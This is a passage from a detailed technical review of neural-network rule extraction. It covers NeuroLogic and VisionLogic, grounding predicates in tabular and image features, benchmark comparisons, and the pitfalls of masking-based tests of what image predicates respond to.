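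Geng and colleagues find the boxes with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For a single box, such a program can have these unknowns: a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for each feature, and for each training example $k$ a number $y_k$ that is 1 if the example has to lie inside the box and 0 if it need not. The program is then

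$$\text{maximise } \sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_i - M(1-y_k) \;\le\; x_{k,i} \;\le\; u_i + M(1-y_k) \ \text{ for all } i, k$$

with one more condition: the predicate must be true at every corner of the box. $M$ is a large number that switches off the bounds for examples the box leaves out. Without the corner condition, the best box would simply contain all the examples. With it, the program looks for the box that covers the most examples without crossing the neuron's boundary.

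Checking the corners is enough because the boundary is flat. If all the corners are on the true side, so is every point in the box. A box over four features has 16 corners, but one linear predicate only needs to be checked at the corner where its weighted sum is smallest. That corner has the lower bound of each feature with a positive weight and the upper bound of each feature with a negative weight.

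### The Iris flowers

Geng and colleagues worked through all of this on the Iris data, a standard teaching example with 50 flowers from each of three species: Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. Each flower has four measurements, the length and width of its sepals and of its petals. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons on 120 of the flowers and kept 30 for testing. From the neurons that contributed most they built eight predicates, which gave three rules after some merging:

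$$P_3 \wedge P_{10} \wedge P_{11} \Rightarrow \text{Setosa}$$

$$P_5 \wedge P_6 \wedge P_9 \Rightarrow \text{Virginica}$$

$$\neg P_3 \wedge \neg P_4 \wedge \neg P_8 \wedge \neg P_{10} \wedge \neg P_{11} \Rightarrow \text{Versicolor}$$

Versicolor has no predicates of its own, so the third rule recognises it by the absence of the others. The patterns behind these rules classify 118 of the 120 training flowers and 29 of the 30 test flowers correctly, and they mix up the species exactly as often as the network does. Because of the merging, a flower satisfies both the Virginica rule and the Versicolor rule if $P_5$, $P_6$ and $P_9$ are true and the other five are false. This happens for three of the 150 flowers, all of them Virginica, so anyone who uses the rules has to give Virginica priority.

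For the Setosa rule, the box program returned a range for each measurement. The sepal ranges run from the smallest to the largest value in the data, so they exclude no flower. Only the upper limit on petal length is needed, and Geng and colleagues reduced the rule to "petal length ≤ −0.743". The number is negative because it is in standardised units, which count standard deviations from the average, and the limit is below average. Petal length in the data averages 3.76 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.76 cm, so the rule becomes "a flower with petals shorter than about 2.45 cm is a Setosa".

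This is a good translation by most standards, because it replaces three neurons and their 12 weights with one number that anyone can check with a ruler. But it translates the three predicates together, so it doesn't show what $P_3$ contributes that $P_{10}$ does not. It is also reliable only for flowers like those in the data. Without the sepal ranges, the three predicates may be false for a plant with short petals and very large sepals.

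Other translations are also good. The longest Setosa petal in the data measures 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of any other species 3.0 cm, so any cutoff between those lengths gives the same answers. Petal width works too, since no Setosa petal is wider than 0.6 cm and no other is narrower than 1.0 cm. "Short petals" and "narrow petals" therefore both agree with the Setosa rule on all 150 flowers. The translation is underdetermined even with four features and a tiny network, although here we could easily resolve this by running the network on made-up measurements for a flower with short, wide petals.

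The Virginica rule needs two boxes. Converted to centimetres, it is

$$(\text{length} \ge 4.95 \wedge \text{width} \le 1.75) \vee (\text{length} \ge 4.75 \wedge \text{width} \ge 1.75) \Rightarrow \text{Virginica}$$

with both measurements taken on the petals. Wide petals qualify at a slightly shorter length than narrow ones. The step of 2 mm is all that the boxes preserve of the neurons' exchange between length and width.

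Geng and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.83% for their rule-based model and 96.67% for a decision tree. The first figure can only be 115 correct out of the 120 training flowers, and the second would be 116 on the same flowers. The rules over hidden predicates classified 118 of those flowers correctly, so 95.83% is presumably the accuracy of the translated rules. If so, translating the rules into boxes reduced the number of correct classifications by three.

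They also point out that the tree and the translated rules look alike, since both mainly use petal length to pick out Setosa. This similarity is weaker support for the translation than it seems, because it has two possible explanations. The network may have learned the same pattern as the tree, or the box program, which rewards covering the training data, may have found the pattern in the data and attached it to the network. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the translated rules on flowers where the network and the tree disagree could.

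### Choosing a language and a price for length

The later version of the paper replaces the three translations with one more general method, program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short formula that reproduces given results. The user first sets a language $\mathcal{L}$ of allowed expressions. Its smallest pieces compare some function of the features with a number, $f(x) \le \theta$ or $f(x) > \theta$, where $f$ can be a single feature, a weighted sum, a polynomial or even a trigonometric function. AND, OR and NOT join the pieces together. The search then looks for the expression $\phi$ that minimises

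$$\text{error}(\phi) + \lambda \cdot \Omega(\phi)$$

where the error measures how badly $\phi$ matches the predicate on the examples, $\Omega$ measures its complexity (for instance, the number of conditions), and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a simpler expression.

Suppose three expressions are candidate translations of one predicate, and $\Omega$ counts every feature and weight in each expression. The scores below use invented error rates, and the lowest score in each column is best.

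| Expression | Error | Complexity | Score at λ = 0.004 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut on petal length | 6% | 1 | 0.064 | 0.070 | **0.080** |
| Two boxes on length and width | 2% | 4 | 0.036 | **0.060** | 0.100 |
| Weighted sum of four features | 0% | 8 | **0.032** | 0.080 | 0.160 |

Each value of $\lambda$ produces a different translation of the same predicate, and nothing in the network makes one value better than another. A botanist measuring plants in a field with a ruler would want a high $\lambda$, while an engineer looking for the cause of a rare error would want a low one.

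The measure of complexity matters just as much. If $\Omega$ counts comparisons instead, the weighted sum has a complexity of 1 and no error, so the search selects it at every $\lambda$. For a first-layer predicate, the search would then return the inequality it started from. If the language doesn't allow weighted sums at all, the search can only return cuts and boxes. Grounding is therefore subjective for tabular data because the user explicitly sets the language, the complexity measure and $\lambda$.

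Geng and colleagues fit each translation only to examples of the class that the predicate helps to recognise, which can favour a useless translation. If a predicate is true for 90% of those examples, the expression "always true" has an error of just 10% and the lowest possible complexity. But it would be useless, because the predicate helps to recognise the class by being false for most of the other classes. Adding examples from the other classes to the fit would fix this.

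Their experiments on tables also did not test the richer language. For speed, they translated the predicates with C5.0, a standard decision tree algorithm that uses only cuts on single features.

### Hidden units that already had names

The question of which language to use is about as old as rule extraction. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started from rules that experts had written, turned them into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted the improved rules. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. According to the biological literature, a promoter needs the right bases at two contact sites, "minus 35" and "minus 10" (named for their distance from the start of the gene), and the right "conformation", or twist of the DNA. The network had hidden units for each of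 these conditions, so these units had names before training began. Training was needed because the original rules rejected all 106 examples, including the 53 real promoters.

The names remain correct after training only if the units keep their meanings. Towell and Shavlik therefore assumed that "training does not significantly alter the meaning of units". Their evidence is a brief report that the meanings were usually quite stable in the trained networks they examined. They also cite 1986 work by Sutton which suggests that the assumption may not hold in general.

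The rules they extracted allow a partial check. The rules for the minus-10 unit still refer only to bases at the minus-10 site, so the name remains correct as a location, but the condition has changed. The original rules required every listed base to match, while the new ones accept partial matches and count some bases as evidence against a promoter. The network had also learned to disregard conformation, so someone relying on the units' original names would have wrongly believed that the twist of the DNA affected its answer.

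Towell and Shavlik also changed the language of the rules. They had noticed that ordinary rules often repeated one pattern with small variations, so they searched for rules of the form "if at least $M$ of these $N$ conditions hold". One rule requiring three of four conditions replaces four ordinary rules. For the promoter network, a method that could only list ordinary combinations produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and even an abbreviated set had dozens of rules. The $M$-of-$N$ method described a trained network in nine rules, though some of them involve weights. One explanation they offer is that a protein can bind to the promoter's DNA at several points, and the promoter works if enough of those bonds form. They suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest. If they are right, knowledge of a field can guide the choice of language as well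 as supply the names, so that choice is less arbitrary than the $\lambda$ example might suggest.

On a second DNA task, their $M$-of-$N$ rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples, but on only 31% of those that the network got wrong. The rules were therefore a much less reliable guide to the network's mistakes, which are often what people want explained.

### How the methods compare on tables

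Few networks come with named units, and most later methods write their rules directly in the input features. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE uses a decision tree to find rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then uses another tree to translate the whole "if" part of each rule into input features. CGXPLAIN, from *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023), first looks for rules that predict the network's answers directly from the inputs, and adds rules from the hidden layers only if they raise fidelity. It applies a penalty for every rule and another for every condition. The user sets both penalties, which serve the same purpose as $\lambda$. Hemker and colleagues present this as a way to adapt explanations to different users.

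Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with these two methods and with a C5.0 tree that ignores the hidden layers. They used four tasks:

- **XOR:** 1,000 artificial points, each with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer is yes if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, and the other eight numbers are irrelevant.
- **MB-ER:** 1,980 breast cancer patients with 1,000 gene and clinical variables each. The task is to predict whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors.
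- **MB-HIST:** 1,694 breast cancer patients with 1,004 gene measurements each. The task is to tell two types of tumour apart.
- **MAGIC:** 19,020 simulated telescope recordings with ten features each. The task is to tell gamma rays from background radiation.

The two cancer tasks come from *REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues), which developed rule extraction for health data. Each cell below gives accuracy and fidelity, both in percent, and the total number of conditions in the rules.

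| Task | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 52.6 / 53.0 / 0 | 91.8 / 91.4 / 263 | 96.7 / 92.4 / 10 | 89.6 / 90.3 / 73 |
| MB-ER | 92.7 / 93.0 / 72 | 94.1 / 94.7 / 138 | 92.4 / 94.7 / 22 | 92.8 / 92.7 / 21 |
| MB-HIST | 87.9 / 89.3 / 35 | 88.9 / 89.4 / 75 | 89.4 / 89.1 / 28 | 90.7 / 92.0 / 10 |
| MAGIC | 82.8 / 85.4 / 209 | 84.6 / 87.4 / 1,513 | 84.4 / 91.5 / 12 | 84.6 / 90.8 / 22 |

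NeuroLogic's totals are estimated by multiplying the number of clauses by their average length. The table uses the 93.0% fidelity that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured for C5.0 on MB-ER. The two later papers print 89.3%, which looks like a copying error because it is the same as the figure for MB-HIST.

NeuroLogic does best on MB-HIST and is much faster than ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN on every task (6 seconds on MB-ER, where CGXPLAIN takes nearly 8 minutes). It has lower fidelity than CGXPLAIN on the other three tasks, and on XOR it has lower accuracy and fidelity than both. XOR is the only task where the correct rule is known. Two clauses with two conditions each express it: the first number is above one half and the second below, or the reverse. CGXPLAIN uses about 10 conditions and NeuroLogic about 73. C5.0 finds nothing, because a tree chooses one feature at a time and neither number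 alone helps predict the answer.

Geng and colleagues write that NeuroLogic consistently gives the most concise explanations, but the figures they cite for MB-HIST compare an average with a total. They report an average clause length of 2.7 for NeuroLogic and 27.8 for CGXPLAIN. The 27.8 is the number of conditions in all of CGXPLAIN's rules together, which is how Hemker and colleagues define complexity. CGXPLAIN had about five rules on this task, so its clauses averaged five or six conditions. NeuroLogic's 2.7 must be an average, because 3.6 clauses can't contain only 2.7 conditions in total.

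The two earlier papers agree on the length of ECLAIRE's rules, but one gives the average per rule and the other the total. For XOR, 87 rules with an average of 3.03 conditions make 263.6 conditions, and the later paper gives a total of 263. Geng and colleagues noticed the different figures and mistakenly concluded that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had underestimated theirs. On average, NeuroLogic's clauses are longer than ECLAIRE's on three of the four tasks, but it uses far fewer of them, so its rule sets are still much shorter overall. Its rule sets are clearly shorter than CGXPLAIN's on MB-HIST, about equal on MB-ER, and longer on the other two tasks. If the counts refer to hidden predicates, each of which needs its own tree as a translation, the finished rules are longer than the table shows.

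The good result on MB-HIST also needs caution because 91.3% of the patients have the same type of tumour, so a rule that always names that type would be right more often than any method in the table. Fidelity can mislead in the same way if the network also nearly always names the common type. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore prefer AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the rare type above a random patient with the common one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The network scored 88.4% and ECLAIRE's rules 77.4%, a much larger gap than in accuracy (91.2% against 88.9%). Geng and colleagues report no AUC for NeuroLogic.

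### Short rules about a thousand variables

Each condition in a rule for MB-ER concerns a laboratory measurement, such as the activity of a named gene. Under the definition in Zhang and colleagues' survey, these terms come from domain knowledge, and a rule with three or four of them is short enough to hold in mind. The genes in the rule determine whether it would help an oncologist understand the tumour or the network better. She would immediately understand a condition on ESR1, which codes for the oestrogen receptor, but a condition on a gene whose activity merely rises and falls with ESR1 could predict almost as well and lead her to look for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

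With a thousand variables, many of them correlated, many can stand in for the ones the network uses. Hemker and colleagues warn that when features aren't independent, the extracted rules aren't guaranteed to use the same variables as the network. They also found that ECLAIRE can give different rules for the same network when only the random seed changes. CGXPLAIN always gives the same rules, but those rules can still name the wrong gene.

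The same problem arises in cancer research, where a short list of named genes can predict an outcome without explaining it. A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined activity predicts how patients will fare, and researchers often take a signature's success as a clue to the biology of the disease. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet and colleagues (2011) compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Eleven signatures predicted outcomes less well than the median random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of their random sets.

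*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* disputes part of this. Venet and colleagues had also shown that three signatures unrelated to cancer, one of them for social defeat in mice, were associated with outcomes. The reply points out that these associations were fairly weak and came from a single group of patients, and argues that a signature with a real biological basis should also work in independent groups. It gives the counterexample of signatures that a computer had optimised on one group, which separated high-risk from low-risk patients extremely well there but were completely uninformative in others.

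Testing on new patients would weed out rules that fit one data set by luck, but not rules that use a stand-in gene whose activity tracks that of ESR1 in every group of patients. To find out whether the *network* relies on the gene in the rule, researchers have to change that gene's value in the input, keep the other 999 fixed, and check whether the predicate changes. This is easy with tabular data, though the altered record may describe a combination of gene activities that no real tumour has.

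## Why images are harder, and how predicates are tied to parts of a picture

Changing one gene's value in a table can reveal something about a predicate, but changing one pixel of a photograph rarely does. Geng and colleagues remark that images make grounding worse. Several difficulties contribute to this, and solving one may not solve the others.

### Pixels, bent boundaries and corners

A bright pixel may belong to a dog's tooth in one photo and to a cloud in the next, whereas high blood pressure means much the same thing in every patient. If the camera moves slightly, almost every pixel value changes although the picture still shows the same dog. So although a condition such as "the pixel in row 112, column 80 has a brightness of at least 0.6" is clear and anyone can check it, pixels fail the requirement in Zhang and colleagues' survey that a rule's inputs be interpretable. Geng and colleagues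 compare this with reading, where people attend to words rather than letters.

Most predicates in image networks also lack the simple shape of a half-space. Suppose a neuron in the second layer adds up two first-layer neurons that respond to the same pixel, whose brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1:

$$z(x) = \max(0,\ x - 0.6) + \max(0,\ 0.3 - x)$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the predicate is true only when the brightness is at least 0.7 or at most 0.2, so no single cut can express it. A layer of 256 such neurons has up to $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, on-off combinations, and each can give the next layer a different linear formula. An exact description of one second-layer predicate could therefore need too many pieces to write down, and networks for photographs often have dozens of layers.

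The number of inputs is also a problem, because the box-fitting program has a condition for every corner of a box, and a box over $d$ inputs has $2^d$ corners. That makes 16 corners for the Iris flowers, but about $10^{236}$ for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the number of corners has more than 45,000 digits.

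The number of corners is the smallest part of the problem. If the boundary is flat, only the corner with the smallest weighted sum needs checking, and Geng and colleagues suggest checking a sample of corners. A faster program would still return a box with 1,568 bounds for a 784-pixel digit, too many for anyone to read. For a deeper predicate the boundary is not flat, so even checking every corner would not prove that the predicate holds inside the box.

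### What each step costs on handwritten digits

An experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gives a rough measure of how much less accurate a readable account of a network is than the network itself. Geng and colleagues took a ready-made network with four layers of 256 neurons and built predicates from its first hidden layer, about 18 per digit. These predicates are still half-spaces, whose boundaries are flat, so the experiment separates the difficulty of working with pixels from the difficulty of bent boundaries.

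They built clauses from the training pictures in the usual way but threw out patterns with fewer than three true predicates, which left about 1,636 clauses per digit. MNIST has around 6,000 training pictures of each digit, so there is one clause for every three or four pictures, and the rule for a digit is closer to a list of examples than to a definition.

| Model | Training pictures | Test pictures |
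|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.09% | 97.64% |
| Rules over hidden predicates | 91.32% | 89.38% |

Replacing the network with rules lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points on both sets. The rules assign a digit only when a picture matches one of that digit's patterns and none of any other digit's, so some of the loss probably comes from pictures left undecided rather than misclassified. Geng and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rules can leave a picture undecided, whereas the network always assigns a digit.

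They then translated the predicates into pixels, and accuracy fell to 83.44%. They don't say whether this figure is for training or test pictures. The translation lowered accuracy by another 5.9 points if the figure is for test pictures, or 7.9 if it is for training pictures. Either way, the drop is roughly as large as the one from extracting the rules.

The translation relies on something people know about pictures, which is that neighbouring pixels belong together. Each first-layer neuron has 784 weights, one per pixel, and arranged in a 28 by 28 grid they look like a blurry digit. One neuron's grid resembles a 1 that leans left, another's a 1 that leans right. Two more resemble the top and bottom halves of a 5. Geng and colleagues treat each grid as a template and count how many bright pixels in the picture fall on strong weights in the template:

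$$\hat p_j(x) = 1 \iff \#\{\, i : x_i \ge t_x \ \text{and}\ W_{ji} \ge t_j \,\} > m$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $W_{ji}$ is neuron $j$'s weight for it, and $t_x$, $t_j$ and $m$ are cutoffs that the researchers tune. Anyone can check by eye whether the picture overlaps the shape in more than $m$ places. But this condition ignores negative weights, which make ink in the wrong place count against a digit. An entirely white square would satisfy every template, and an 8 contains most of the strokes of a 3. Ignoring negative weights may therefore account for part of the loss.

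Templates work at all on MNIST because its makers scaled and centred the digits, so a given pixel nearly always plays the same role. In ordinary photographs, a dog can appear anywhere, at any size, facing either way.

### Moving the predicates to the end of the network

For photographs, Geng and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and ImageNet, which has over a million training photos in 1,000 classes. They built 15 predicates per class from the last layer before the output. The network classified 76.13% of pictures correctly, and the extracted rules classified 71.27% correctly. The rules averaged 236 clauses per class.

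The loss of about five points is smaller than for digits, even though photographs are harder. The choice of layer is a likely reason, though the rules and predicates in the two experiments also differ in other ways. The network has done most of its computation by the last layer, and its answer is just a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. Predicates from the first layer are easy to write in terms of pixels, but rules built from them need thousands of clauses. Predicates from the last layer make shorter rules, but nobody can write them in terms of pixels.

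To translate these late predicates, Geng and colleagues asked which part of a particular picture keeps a predicate true. They no longer tried to describe which inputs make it true in general.

### Finding the region

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 keeps a rough map of the picture up to its last layers. Each unit's final activation is the average of a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell of the grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, though it also draws on the surroundings. In NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues enlarged this grid to the size of the photo, masked the area where it was highest, and checked whether the predicate turned off. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VISIONLOGIC*, developed the idea into a full procedure. Its earlier versions worked like this:

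1. **Guess a box.** For a convolutional network, keep the area where the unit's response is above 15% of its peak, and draw a box around the largest connected piece. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process them much as language models process words. For these, start with a central box that covers 90% of the picture.
2. **Remove it.** Fill the box with random noise, or blur it, and run the network again. The predicate has to turn off.
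3. **Keep only it.** Paste the contents of the box onto a canvas of noise. The predicate has to turn on.
4. **Shrink it.** Try up to ten random boxes inside the current one, each with about 90% of its area. Move to one that passes, and repeat until none of the ten does. After 22 successful rounds, about a tenth of the original area remains.
5. **Tidy up.** Run the search five times and keep the smallest box. Trim it to the foreground object with a separate program that outlines objects, and test it again.
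6. **Name it.** Look at the regions from many pictures and decide what they have in common.

If $R$ is the region, the tests in steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$p(x \text{ without } R) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\text{only } R) = 1$$

In this picture, the region is both necessary and sufficient for the predicate to hold. Everything before step 6 produces coordinates, such as "the area from pixel 40 to pixel 95 across". The region is linked to a concept only when a person looks at a row of cut-outs and decides they show beaks.

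The September 2026 version changes much of this. It first selects the units that matter for a given picture. It ranks the last-layer units by how much each contributes to the winning class (weight times activation), then adds their contributions to the scores of all classes one unit at a time, stopping as soon as the winning class has the highest partial score. The median picture needs one unit in ResNet-50, three in the transformer ViT, four in the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and seven in the transformer Swin. For each class, a unit's threshold is its lowest activation among the pictures of that class for which the method selected it.

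The search now runs in the opposite direction. A heat map shows which areas of the image the unit's activation seems to depend on. The program blurs boxes covering the hottest areas, then adds less hot ones until the predicate becomes false, and accepts the first set of boxes that has this effect. If none does, it tries another kind of heat map. Geng and colleagues no longer require the region to be enough on its own. They have also stopped testing the trimmed outlines, because contours or surroundings outside them may matter.

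With this method they found a region that, when blurred, turned the predicate off for 99.3% of the predicates they tested in ViT and 89.9% in ResNet-50. But on ResNet-50, a search with random boxes of similar area worked for 81.4%. So for most of these predicates, turning the predicate off by blurring a box is weak evidence that the box was special.

The threshold is one possible explanation. Suppose a unit's average over the grid is 1.00 and its threshold is 0.95. Removing any part of the picture that contributes more than 5% of the total will turn the predicate off, wherever that part is. If the average were 2.00 with the same threshold, the part would have to contribute more than half. The same pair of ears could pass the test in one photo and fail in another only because the unit's average was further above the threshold in the second. Reporting how far the activation falls, alongside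 the fall for random boxes of the same size, would be more informative than a yes or no.

### How much of the network the rules capture

An earlier version of VisionLogic also turned its predicates into a classifier. For each class $c$ it ranked all predicates by how typical they were of the class. For a picture with $m$ true predicates it then computed their average rank,

$$S(x, c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,:\, p_i(x) = 1} \text{rank}_c(p_i)$$

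and chose the class with the lowest average. If the three true predicates in a photo rank 1st, 2nd and 6th for jays but 4th, 9th and 20th for kites, the averages are 3 and 11, and the answer is "jay". Geng and colleagues tested this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Coverage is the share of pictures for which the method gave any explanation, and they measured fidelity only on those. The last column multiplies the two.

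| Network | Coverage | Fidelity where covered | Same answer as the network, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.48% | 75.42% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.77% | 86.07% | 72% |
| ViT-B | 80.48% | 87.55% | 70% |
| Swin-T | 88.64% | 78.60% | 70% |

These figures are respectable for a problem with 1,000 possible answers, and Geng and colleagues knew of no earlier method that extracted explicit rules on this scale. But a person could no longer read through the rules. In the first version, from March 2025, the rules used between 567 and 1,227 predicates per class, and each predicate would need a translation.

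The latest version leaves this table out. Its short lists of units always give the network's answer, because the method keeps adding units until they do. The lists are easy to read and faithful to single decisions, but they are not rules that can classify a picture on their own, because someone has to run the network first to know which answer to aim for. The long rules were hard to read but generalised to new pictures.

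### One predicate, several names

Geng and colleagues found that a single predicate can depend on regions showing different concepts. In ResNet-50, predicate 1878 depends on the ears in pictures of foxes and the tops of the buildings in pictures of churches. They point out that both are triangular, which may explain why the network uses one unit for both. Testing the predicate on a few photos of tents and party hats would help to decide whether it means "fox ears or church tops" or "a pointed triangular shape".

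In NeuroLogic, predicate 538 depends on the windows and doors of churches and on the windscreens and side windows of garbage trucks. The English word "windows" nearly covers both. Whether a predicate seems to have one meaning or two depends partly on whether the reader's language has a word for what the cases share.

Units are often shared among many more classes. One ConvNeXt unit is selected for at least 1% of the pictures in each of 534 of the 1,000 classes, and one Swin unit in each of 327. VisionLogic's latest version therefore gives a unit a separate threshold for every class, so that it can stand for ears among foxes and spires among churches. An earlier version avoided separate thresholds because they made the predicates harder to read and reuse. Both choices are defensible, but separate thresholds can turn one unit into hundreds of predicates that each need their own translation,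 while a single threshold requires one translation to fit every class.

Two predicates can also receive the same translation. For the English springer, a dog breed, Geng and colleagues translate predicates 1007 and 940 as "dog nose". The regions differ slightly, with 1007 mostly covering the nostrils and 940 the area between the nostrils and the eyes. They argue that nobody can say exactly where a nose ends, so the word fits both. That is reasonable for a caption but awkward for logic, because a clause in which 1007 is true and 940 is false would read "has a nose and does not have a nose".

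Ordinary words lose information in other ways too. Geng and colleagues put the translated predicates back into a rule:

$$\text{nose} \wedge \text{ears} \wedge \text{legs} \Rightarrow \text{English springer}$$

They report that the rule correctly describes all 892 springers they checked, and that a similar rule with tires, truck body and truck head describes 779 of 904 garbage trucks. These numbers count only the members of each class that fit its rule, not the other pictures that also fit. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and nearly all have noses, ears and legs. For the network to tell a springer from a poodle, the predicates must respond to something narrower than those words describe.

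Moving part of a picture can reveal a bad translation. VisionLogic's predicate 170 stays true when a fox's ears are moved elsewhere in the picture, so the label "fox ears" passes this test. Predicate 1916, which VisionLogic labels "squirrel's tail", becomes false when the tail is moved away from its usual position. A more accurate label would be "squirrel's tail in its usual position".

People can make mistakes even with many examples to look at. The NeuroLogic paper describes predicate 1196 in one passage as picking out the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and nearby buildings, and in another as picking out the truck's body. This may be a misprint in a number, but the procedure would not catch the error either way, because nobody tests the name after choosing it.

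There is also a limit to how well any visible concept can translate a predicate. Geng and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures with projected gradient descent, which typically changes a picture too little for people to notice but enough to alter the network's answer. When they attacked one photo of a jay, predicate 489 ("bird beak") stayed true, predicate 1220 also became true, and the answer changed from "jay" to "tray". If a person can't see any difference between the original and altered pictures, every visible concept has the same truth value for both. Predicate 1220 doesn't, so no visible concept matches it on every possible input. One might still match it on ordinary photographs, which is enough for most purposes.

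### What a masked picture is evidence of

Masking tests assume that hiding a region removes what was there and changes nothing else. But random noise can also turn on new predicates. When Geng and colleagues added noise to whole pictures until ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer, the main cause in 921 of 1,000 cases was new predicates turning on rather than old ones turning off. They warn that noise can produce unstable results and prefer blurring.

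Other fillers cause milder forms of the same problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes pictures that ResNet-50 puts in plausible but wrong categories when part of them is masked. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill the hole, and the network processes the filler as part of the scene. Researchers call the resulting distortion missingness bias. A vision transformer can avoid it because it receives a picture as separate patches, some of which can be left out. In the paper's examples, transformers still classify the pictures correctly when patches are missing. Leaving out patches is a good remedy for transformers, but it isn't possible with ResNet-50, and a region whose edges cut across patches has to be rounded to whole patches.

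An easier safeguard is to hide the same amount of the picture somewhere else and compare the effects. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) did this for networks that work on pictures including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions. Masking the eighth of the picture that seemed most relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than masking a random eighth in every case but one (a ResNet on skin lesions). This comparison is much better evidence for the maps of relevant regions than the drop in accuracy alone. The paper still cautions that masked pictures can be unlike the training data.

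**One part of a picture can have several properties.** A fox's ear has a triangular outline, a furry texture and a reddish colour. Masking the ear removes all three, so the test shows where the predicate's evidence lies but not what kind of evidence it is. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) separated the properties by damaging one at a time across the whole picture. They smoothed away texture while keeping edges, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys shape but leaves texture and colour. An influential earlier study had put properties in conflict, for example by giving a boat the texture of a chair, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture.

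Burgert and colleagues, however, found that a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% when they cut each picture into a grid of nine pieces and shuffled them. It kept only 28% when they used 36 pieces, which breaks up the shapes of parts such as ears, while people kept 76%. Shuffled pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so the new edges between pieces may cause some of the fall to 28%. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% with 36 pieces, so the result depends heavily on the particular network.

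Their measurements also show a weakness in blurring, the method VisionLogic prefers. A standard (Gaussian) blur left about 35% of the texture in their test pictures and 66% of the shape. It also leaves a region's average colour nearly unchanged, so a predicate that tracked the red of a fox's fur could stay true after blurring, and the search would move on to another region or give up. Burgert and colleagues found that medical image models rely on colour while models for ordinary photographs rely on shape, so this matters more for medical images.

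Hiding a region also gives a misleading result if something else in the picture can keep the predicate true. Suppose a photo of a church shows a tower and a door. The table gives the results for a predicate that needs both and for one that needs only one of them.

| Test | Needs both tower and door | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tower | turns off | stays on |
| Hide the door | turns off | stays on |
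| Hide both | turns off | turns off |
| Show only the tower | off | on |

If either of two parts is enough to make a predicate true, hiding one part at a time would suggest that neither matters. VisionLogic's top-ranked predicates for churches and squirrels stay true when any single part is masked but become false when the whole object is masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that these predicates encode the entire church or squirrel. The same results would follow if either a tower or a door were enough, or any two of five parts. Showing the tower alone would help distinguish these possibilities, but the latest version of VisionLogic no longer requires this kind of test. It does blur separate areas at the same time when the heat map highlights them, so it can identify a tower and a door together, but this doesn't show whether the predicate needed both.

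Work on image classifiers offers a more systematic method, which also applies to predicates because a predicate is a yes-or-no output too. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) assigns each pixel a responsibility of $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes it and is enough for the classification. If the 2,000 pixels of a tower are just enough, and so are the 5,000 pixels of a door, each tower pixel gets 1/2,000 and each door pixel gets 1/5,000. Both parts get some responsibility, although hiding only one of them doesn't change the classification. The definition assumes that a completely masked picture is classified differently, which researchers can check by running the classifier on one.

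Such sets are hard to find. Even a picture divided into only 49 blocks has about 563 trillion combinations of blocks to show or hide, so programs have to take shortcuts. A set that is just enough may also be poor evidence. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which compares the minimal sets of pixels that different networks need, notes that a network sometimes gives the right answer from such a set with very low confidence.

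*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that, for a monotonic classifier, any region of a picture that is sufficient for the answer must overlap any region that is necessary for it. A classifier is monotonic if revealing more of the original picture never changes a correct answer it already gives from less. If the two regions did not overlap, one could hide the necessary region, leave the sufficient one visible, and still get the answer, so the hidden region would not be necessary after all. If searches for the two regions return ones that don't overlap, either one of the searches is wrong or the network is not monotonic on that picture. Checking for overlap takes almost no extra computation once both regions are known, and it would work for predicates as well.

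### When the regions have no everyday names

With photographs, people hardly notice the last step of the procedure, because anyone can look at a row of boxes and see ears. In a medical scan, most people would see grey shapes and could not tell whether the box that turned a predicate off contained anything relevant.

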